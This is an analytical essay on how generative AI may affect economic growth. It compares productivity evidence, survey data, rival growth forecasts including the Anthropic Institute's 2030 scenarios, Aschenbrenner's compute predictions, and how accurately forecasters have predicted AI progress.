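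Some economists who agree with Brynjolfsson about productivity don't attribute the gains to generative AI. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, his co-author Andrew McAfee quotes their colleague Daniel Rock's view that any effect of AI now visible in the statistics probably comes from the machine learning of the 2010s. That fits the rough calculation above, in which generative AI adds less than 0.2 points a year, while Brynjolfsson's 2025 figure is 1.3 points above the average.

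A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta finds productivity gains from AI that vary by sector, according to the trade publication TechInformed. But in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 89 percent of executives said AI had made no difference to their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. American executives expect AI to raise productivity by a total of 2.25 percent over the next three years, or about 0.75 points a year. That would be nearly as large as the acceleration that computers brought in the late 1990s, but far too small to count as explosive growth.

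### Signs that firms are reorganising

Brynjolfsson says he has found "a small cohort of power users" who have AI agents carry out whole processes, finishing in hours what used to take weeks. An AGI economy would need companies like these, but nobody has published a count of them. Most of the other evidence is indirect. In the second quarter of 2026, 47 percent of American employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI tools to improve the way it works, up from 41 percent a quarter earlier (Human Progress' *Organizational AI Adoption Increases Significantly*). That figure could easily include employees whose employer had just bought everyone a chatbot subscription.

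The pattern of AI use within occupations suggests that workers mostly decide for themselves whether to use it. The St. Louis Fed finds that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but a majority of the people doing a given task use AI for it in fewer than 3 percent of tasks. People with similar jobs often differ a lot in how they use AI, and those who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. If employers had redesigned these jobs around AI, most people doing the same task would probably use AI for it, much as every operator in a rebuilt factory used the new electric machines.

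This survey would miss the most drastic redesigns, however, because it covers only tasks that people still do. If an insurer let software handle all its simple claims, no employee would be left to report using AI for them.

In responses to the Census Bureau's extra questions, firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations were more likely to report cutting jobs. After accounting for those factors, how widely workers used AI in their own tasks made no significant difference. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if job cuts come from redesigning a business rather than from giving staff AI assistants.

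New firms may do more than old ones to reorganise the economy around AI. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies in which the number of new firms rose by 10 to 20 percent in the industries where AI helps founders most. They also show that new firms can take decades to change the whole economy. By 1998, two decades after the first mass-market computers, firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42 percent of American workers on payrolls. Many new businesses may not appear in payroll data because the founder works alone. The number of American businesses without employees grew by about 1.6 million in 2024, though nobody knows how many depend on AI.

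### Data that would show how fast firms are changing

The Census Bureau could learn how fast firms are reorganising around AI by repeating its extra questions every year. If the share of firms using AI in four or more functions rose from about 8 percent to a third by 2029, and many of those firms had changed their staffing, reorganisation would be happening much faster than it did with electricity. If half of all firms used AI by then but most still used it in only two or three functions, the comparison with factories that kept their old shafts would fit better. Overall use is easier to predict. In late 2025 just over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were, according to TechInformed.

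Danish records could show whether large firms start to fall below trend as small ones have. But the method used so far relies on comparison with firms that don't use AI, and fewer of these remain. AI use among the Danish firms surveyed rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025, and Bonin and colleagues think the firms still without it are no longer a fair comparison. Researchers will need to compare firms that have redesigned their work with firms that have only bought the tools, and match both groups to their sales. If AI is speeding its own adoption, firms that start redesigning in 2027 should take less time to finish than those that started in 2024.

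Esposito and Zhang propose tracking new work as well as lost work, with a ratio:

paid hours in new activities ÷ paid hours that automation has displaced

A value above 1 would mean new activities use more paid work than automation removes. Early readings would probably be too low, because founders working alone and freelancers may take years to appear on a payroll.

If national productivity grew by close to 3 percent a year through 2029, the increase would be hard to dismiss as one good year. It would be stronger evidence of reorganisation if productivity also rose in hospitals, shops and banks, because software companies and data centre builders could raise the average even if other industries did not change how they work.

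## What forecasters expected and how they have done

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026). Shenk attributes the range to disagreements about how much work AI will be able to do, how quickly firms and regulators will let it do that work, and whether it can take over research. The forecasts near the top of the range come from models of explosive growth.

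Some of the range in forecasts comes from comparing numbers that measure different things. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimates a total gain in total factor productivity of 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. In one of Korinek's scenarios, the economy grows by 18 percent a year. Shenk calls the difference 25-fold, but that compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's annual rate. The annual figures differ about 250-fold, and even they are not directly comparable, because Korinek's also includes whatever additional machines produce.

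### The arithmetic behind the lowest estimate

Acemoglu multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the cost it saves on that work. In his 2024 paper, he started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20 percent of the tasks in the American economy. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI on about 23 percent of those within ten years, which leaves just under 5 percent of all work. Where firms did use it, he expected labour costs to fall by about 27 percent, and labour makes up about 57 percent of total costs:

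0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percent over ten years

Doubling any one of the first three numbers doubles the answer, to 1.4 percent. Doubling two of them gives 2.8 percent, and doubling all three gives 5.7 percent, or a little over half a percentage point a year. Labour's share of costs can't double because it would exceed 100 percent.

Some of these inputs are probably too low, because the 27 percent comes from experiments with early chatbots and the 23 percent from a study of image-recognition software. But even if firms used AI on every task in the economy and saved 27 percent of labour costs each time, the total gain would be about 15 percent, or 1.4 points a year for ten years. The formula can't produce explosive growth with any plausible inputs, because it has no feedback from higher output to more chips or better research.

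Acemoglu expects AI to affect so little work because many tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring staff, have no clear measure of success. He thinks AI will at best imitate the average human at these tasks. Korinek thinks tasks get harder gradually, with no point beyond which AI can't do them.

### The OECD and Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gave lower estimates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an OECD estimate from 2024 of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year, and another from 2025 of 0.4 to 1.3 points in the countries where AI should matter most. The 2024 estimate is for total factor productivity. The other two estimates are for labour productivity, which also rises when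 workers get more equipment, so they should be somewhat higher.

Shenk attributes most of the difference to what happens once AI can do a task. OECD economists expect licensing, liability and regulation to slow the use of AI, especially in health care, which makes up about a tenth of rich economies. They also expect spending to shift towards the services that AI improves least. Goldman's economists expect investors to fund whatever earns a profit, and rules to adapt. Neither forecast requires AI to do most work, and even Goldman's is a gain of only about 16 percent over ten years.

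It is too early to say whether Goldman's forecast was wrong. The decade it covers begins only once businesses have widely adopted AI, and few firms yet use it for more than a handful of functions.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put the rival expectations into a single model of the American economy. Korinek helped write the model in which automating 13 percent of tasks makes growth explosive, and Jones is the leading advocate of the weak-link argument. They wrote the paper with Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory for the Anthropic Institute. These are their assumptions and results, in percent:

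| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | – | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | – | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Productivity gain where they use it | – | 35 | 57 | 123 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | | |
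| GDP above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Labour share of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Unemployment | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |

"Cognitive workers" here means managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, who hold 62 percent of American jobs.

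The model calculates productivity gains by much the same multiplication as Acemoglu. Its modest scenario raises total factor productivity by 0.7 percent, which matches his estimate, but by 2030 rather than over ten years. From the modest scenario to the extreme one, the share of tasks rises 2.5-fold, the use of AI threefold and the gain on each task about 2.7-fold (measured in logarithms, as in the model). Multiplying these increases makes the effect on productivity 20 times as large. Two economists can therefore differ by no more than a factor of three on each measurable input and still differ 20-fold on the productivity gain. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also buy more machines.

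The extreme scenario requires very fast adoption. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could affect 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026 and that people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. That share would have to grow about 21-fold in three and a half years to reach the extreme scenario's 30 percent, compared with threefold for the modest scenario. All three scenarios start from the same point and barely differ before 2028, so today's growth figures can't show which is closest to reality.

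In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and owners of capital get the whole increase in GDP. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been, while wages in other jobs, such as building and driving, are 34 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, would fully compensate cognitive workers.

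Some of these results depend on assumptions that are still uncertain. If companies found it much harder to add chips and other equipment, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9 percent lower than without AI instead of 10 percent higher. If pay adjusted immediately, overall unemployment would be only 3.1 percent, but wages in cognitive jobs would be 42 percent lower.

### What the scenarios leave out

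Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 mainly because they leave out rapid progress in robotics. They also leave out most of the feedback between AI and research. Even in their extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been, and they say the true effect is probably bigger. Growth could therefore be faster than in any of their three scenarios.

It could also be slower, because the model leaves out financial crises and shortages of demand. In a real economy, a wave of defaults on data centre debt could interrupt the investment. And if a fifth of cognitive workers lost their jobs and stopped eating out, restaurants would dismiss people too.

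The scenarios aren't predictions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The 15 percent growth rate is therefore not Anthropic's forecast, and being in the middle does not make the substantial scenario the most likely. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which benefits when people take very powerful AI seriously, and some of the model's starting values come from data on how people use Claude. Readers can change the assumptions in an online version of the model.

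Korinek and colleagues also commissioned a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, expected people to use it for 40 percent of the work it could do, and thought it would cut the time for a suitable task by about a third. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time on such a task, while 49 percent thought it would save at least half.

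When Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, close to the substantial scenario. But only three in ten respondents, or 3,259 people, answered all five questions the model needed. The survey didn't ask about GDP, and most of them had probably never considered what their answers implied for it. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth, the median answer was an average of 2.4 percent a year for 2025 to 2029, which is close to normal.

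### Aschenbrenner's forecasts for chips and power

Forecasts of the AI buildout are easier to check. In a series of essays in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the largest cluster of chips for training AI would grow tenfold every two years:

| | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the largest cluster (H100 equivalents) | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
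| Power for that cluster (gigawatts) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of that cluster | billions | tens of billions | hundreds of billions | over $1 trillion |
| Total AI investment that year | $150 billion | $500 billion | $2 trillion | $8 trillion |

His figure for 2024 was barely a forecast, because companies were already building clusters of that size.

The 2026 figures were real forecasts, and they were mostly good. Epoch AI put the largest site at 760,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026, and Cottier and Bye's comparison of Huawei's campus with Colossus 2 implies about 1.2 million by November. With recent Nvidia chips, a site that size would need roughly a gigawatt and cost a little over $40 billion, as forecast. The investment forecast was too low, since American companies alone are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters this year.

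His later figures will be much harder to reach. If the largest site's computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would pass 10 million H100 equivalents in the second half of 2028, but the plans for Meta's Hyperion already fall short of that trend. A 100-gigawatt cluster in 2030 would need about twice as much power as all American data centres had in early 2026. The $8 trillion is about six times the yearly average that Van Nieuwerburgh projects for the United States through 2032.

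Aschenbrenner also thought AGI was plausible by 2027. The success of his chip forecast is little evidence for this, because companies can buy a million chips whether or not the models they train turn out to be AGI.

### Who expected too little from AI

Forecasts of what AI would be able to do have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were furthest behind, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and the things they expected within six months generally took between six and 18. These are some of the forecasts he checked:

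| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32 percent (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23 percent (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80 percent of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
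| Share of work tasks people do with AI, end of 2025 | 4 percent (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The three hours are hard to reconcile with the 70 minutes that Huxiu reports for Astra, a later model. METR has added harder tasks, which may explain the difference.

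The mathematics forecast was the least accurate. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date that was 28 years too late. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of reaching the mathematics milestone by the end of 2027.

He blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. He assumed that AI progress, which had been faster since 2024, would slow partway back to its earlier trend. He also measured gains in test scores in percentage points instead of ratios. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is a doubling, so an equal gain from 10 percent would reach 20 percent, not 12.

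Even the boldest scenario Todd looked at underestimated AI revenue. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of a very rapid takeoff, had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But by one estimate Todd cites, events overall have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in that scenario. Todd's own revenue forecast may prove too high. He expected the leading AI companies to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $131 billion in the autumn.

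Todd chose which forecasts to check, and the results suit his March 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a different survey, in which the forecasts were more accurate. The median respondent expected a FrontierMath score of 40 percent at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. On a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Forecasters can evidently do well over short periods, but when they were wrong, they rarely overestimated progress.

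### The same growth question for economists and AI experts

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how fast the American economy would grow. They also asked for a forecast that assumed rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. These are the median answers, in percent a year:

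| | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 with rapid progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The groups agree surprisingly well about economic growth this decade. AI experts expect noticeably more growth by mid-century, but their median forecast is still far from explosive, even if AI progress is rapid. With rapid progress, the economists' typical range for the late 2040s is 1 to 7 percent a year, and some AI experts expect well over 10 percent, much higher than their group's median.

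On average, the economists gave a 61 percent chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, and a 14 percent chance that it would be rapid. Even moderate progress meant AI that could do almost any five-day freelance programming job. Many expected ordinary growth anyway because earlier technologies took decades to affect productivity. Others pointed to an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, people with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

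In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, growth from 2025 to 2029 averages about 2.3 percent a year in the modest scenario, 3.6 percent in the substantial one and 7.6 percent in the extreme one. The economists' main forecast is just above the modest scenario. Their forecast for rapid progress is slightly below the substantial scenario, even though it assumes more capable AI than the extreme scenario does, including robots that can work in any home or factory.

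The sample is a weakness. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but the results include only 121. Only two of the economists came from the group chosen for being well known. The economists were also younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for experience and region made little difference.

### Whether good AI forecasts lead to good growth forecasts

Forecasters underestimated AI, but economists' own answers suggest that they are not underestimating growth by a similar amount. If an economist with the median views became certain that AI progress would be rapid, their growth forecast for this decade would rise only from 2.5 to 3.3 percent. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy. They disagree much less about how soon it will arrive. The economist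 Tom Cunningham had argued the reverse.

A good record of forecasting AI revenue is also weak evidence that someone can forecast GDP. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July equals about a third of 1 percent of American output, and some of it comes from customers abroad. A forecaster could be wrong about that revenue by a factor of two and still be almost exactly right about GDP.

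So far, the people who predicted ordinary growth have been right. Todd expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and says there haven't been any. But someone who had never heard of AI could have made the same prediction by assuming that the economy would keep growing about 2 percent a year, so being right doesn't show that these forecasters understand how AI affects growth.

Forecasters have no track record on the harder question of what happens once AI can do most work. Sarma and colleagues warn that very few forecasts about AGI have come due, which makes it hard to know whose to trust. They also describe how unstable these forecasts are. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their date for the full automation of work was 2116. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the previous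 year's survey. Nothing that happened in the economy that year could justify a 48-year shift, so the full-automation forecast probably had little evidence behind it.

### Economists who agree that they should prepare

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed a short statement called "We Must Act Now". Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories within days. The statement says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It calls for research, and for incentives and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

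People with very different forecasts can sign the statement because it uses the words "may" and "could". Someone can agree with every sentence whether they give rapid progress a 14 percent chance or a 90 percent chance. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, notes that the statement is neither a set of predictions nor a policy platform. The image of driving in fog comes from Cunningham, who organised the statement with Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Korinek, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

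Acemoglu signed too, despite his estimate of 0.07 points a year. He explained why in a post quoted by Axios, calling the pursuit of AGI an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work. This is consistent with his low estimate, since AI could take over many jobs while adding very little to productivity. Korinek signed for almost the opposite reason, saying that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt and that AI may give them only a few years. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, although both companies are trying to build the kind of AI that Acemoglu wants the industry to turn away from.

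John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers who followed the statement would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine, and said that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. His objection is much stronger against rules that would restrict AI than against collecting better data or preparing unemployment insurance for a bad year, which would cost little if the forecasts turned out to be wrong.

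The signatories would probably disagree about any particular law. Among the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, 72 percent supported retraining for workers who lose jobs to AI, but only 37 percent supported a universal basic income and 14 percent a job guarantee. Among the public, 57 percent supported a job guarantee.
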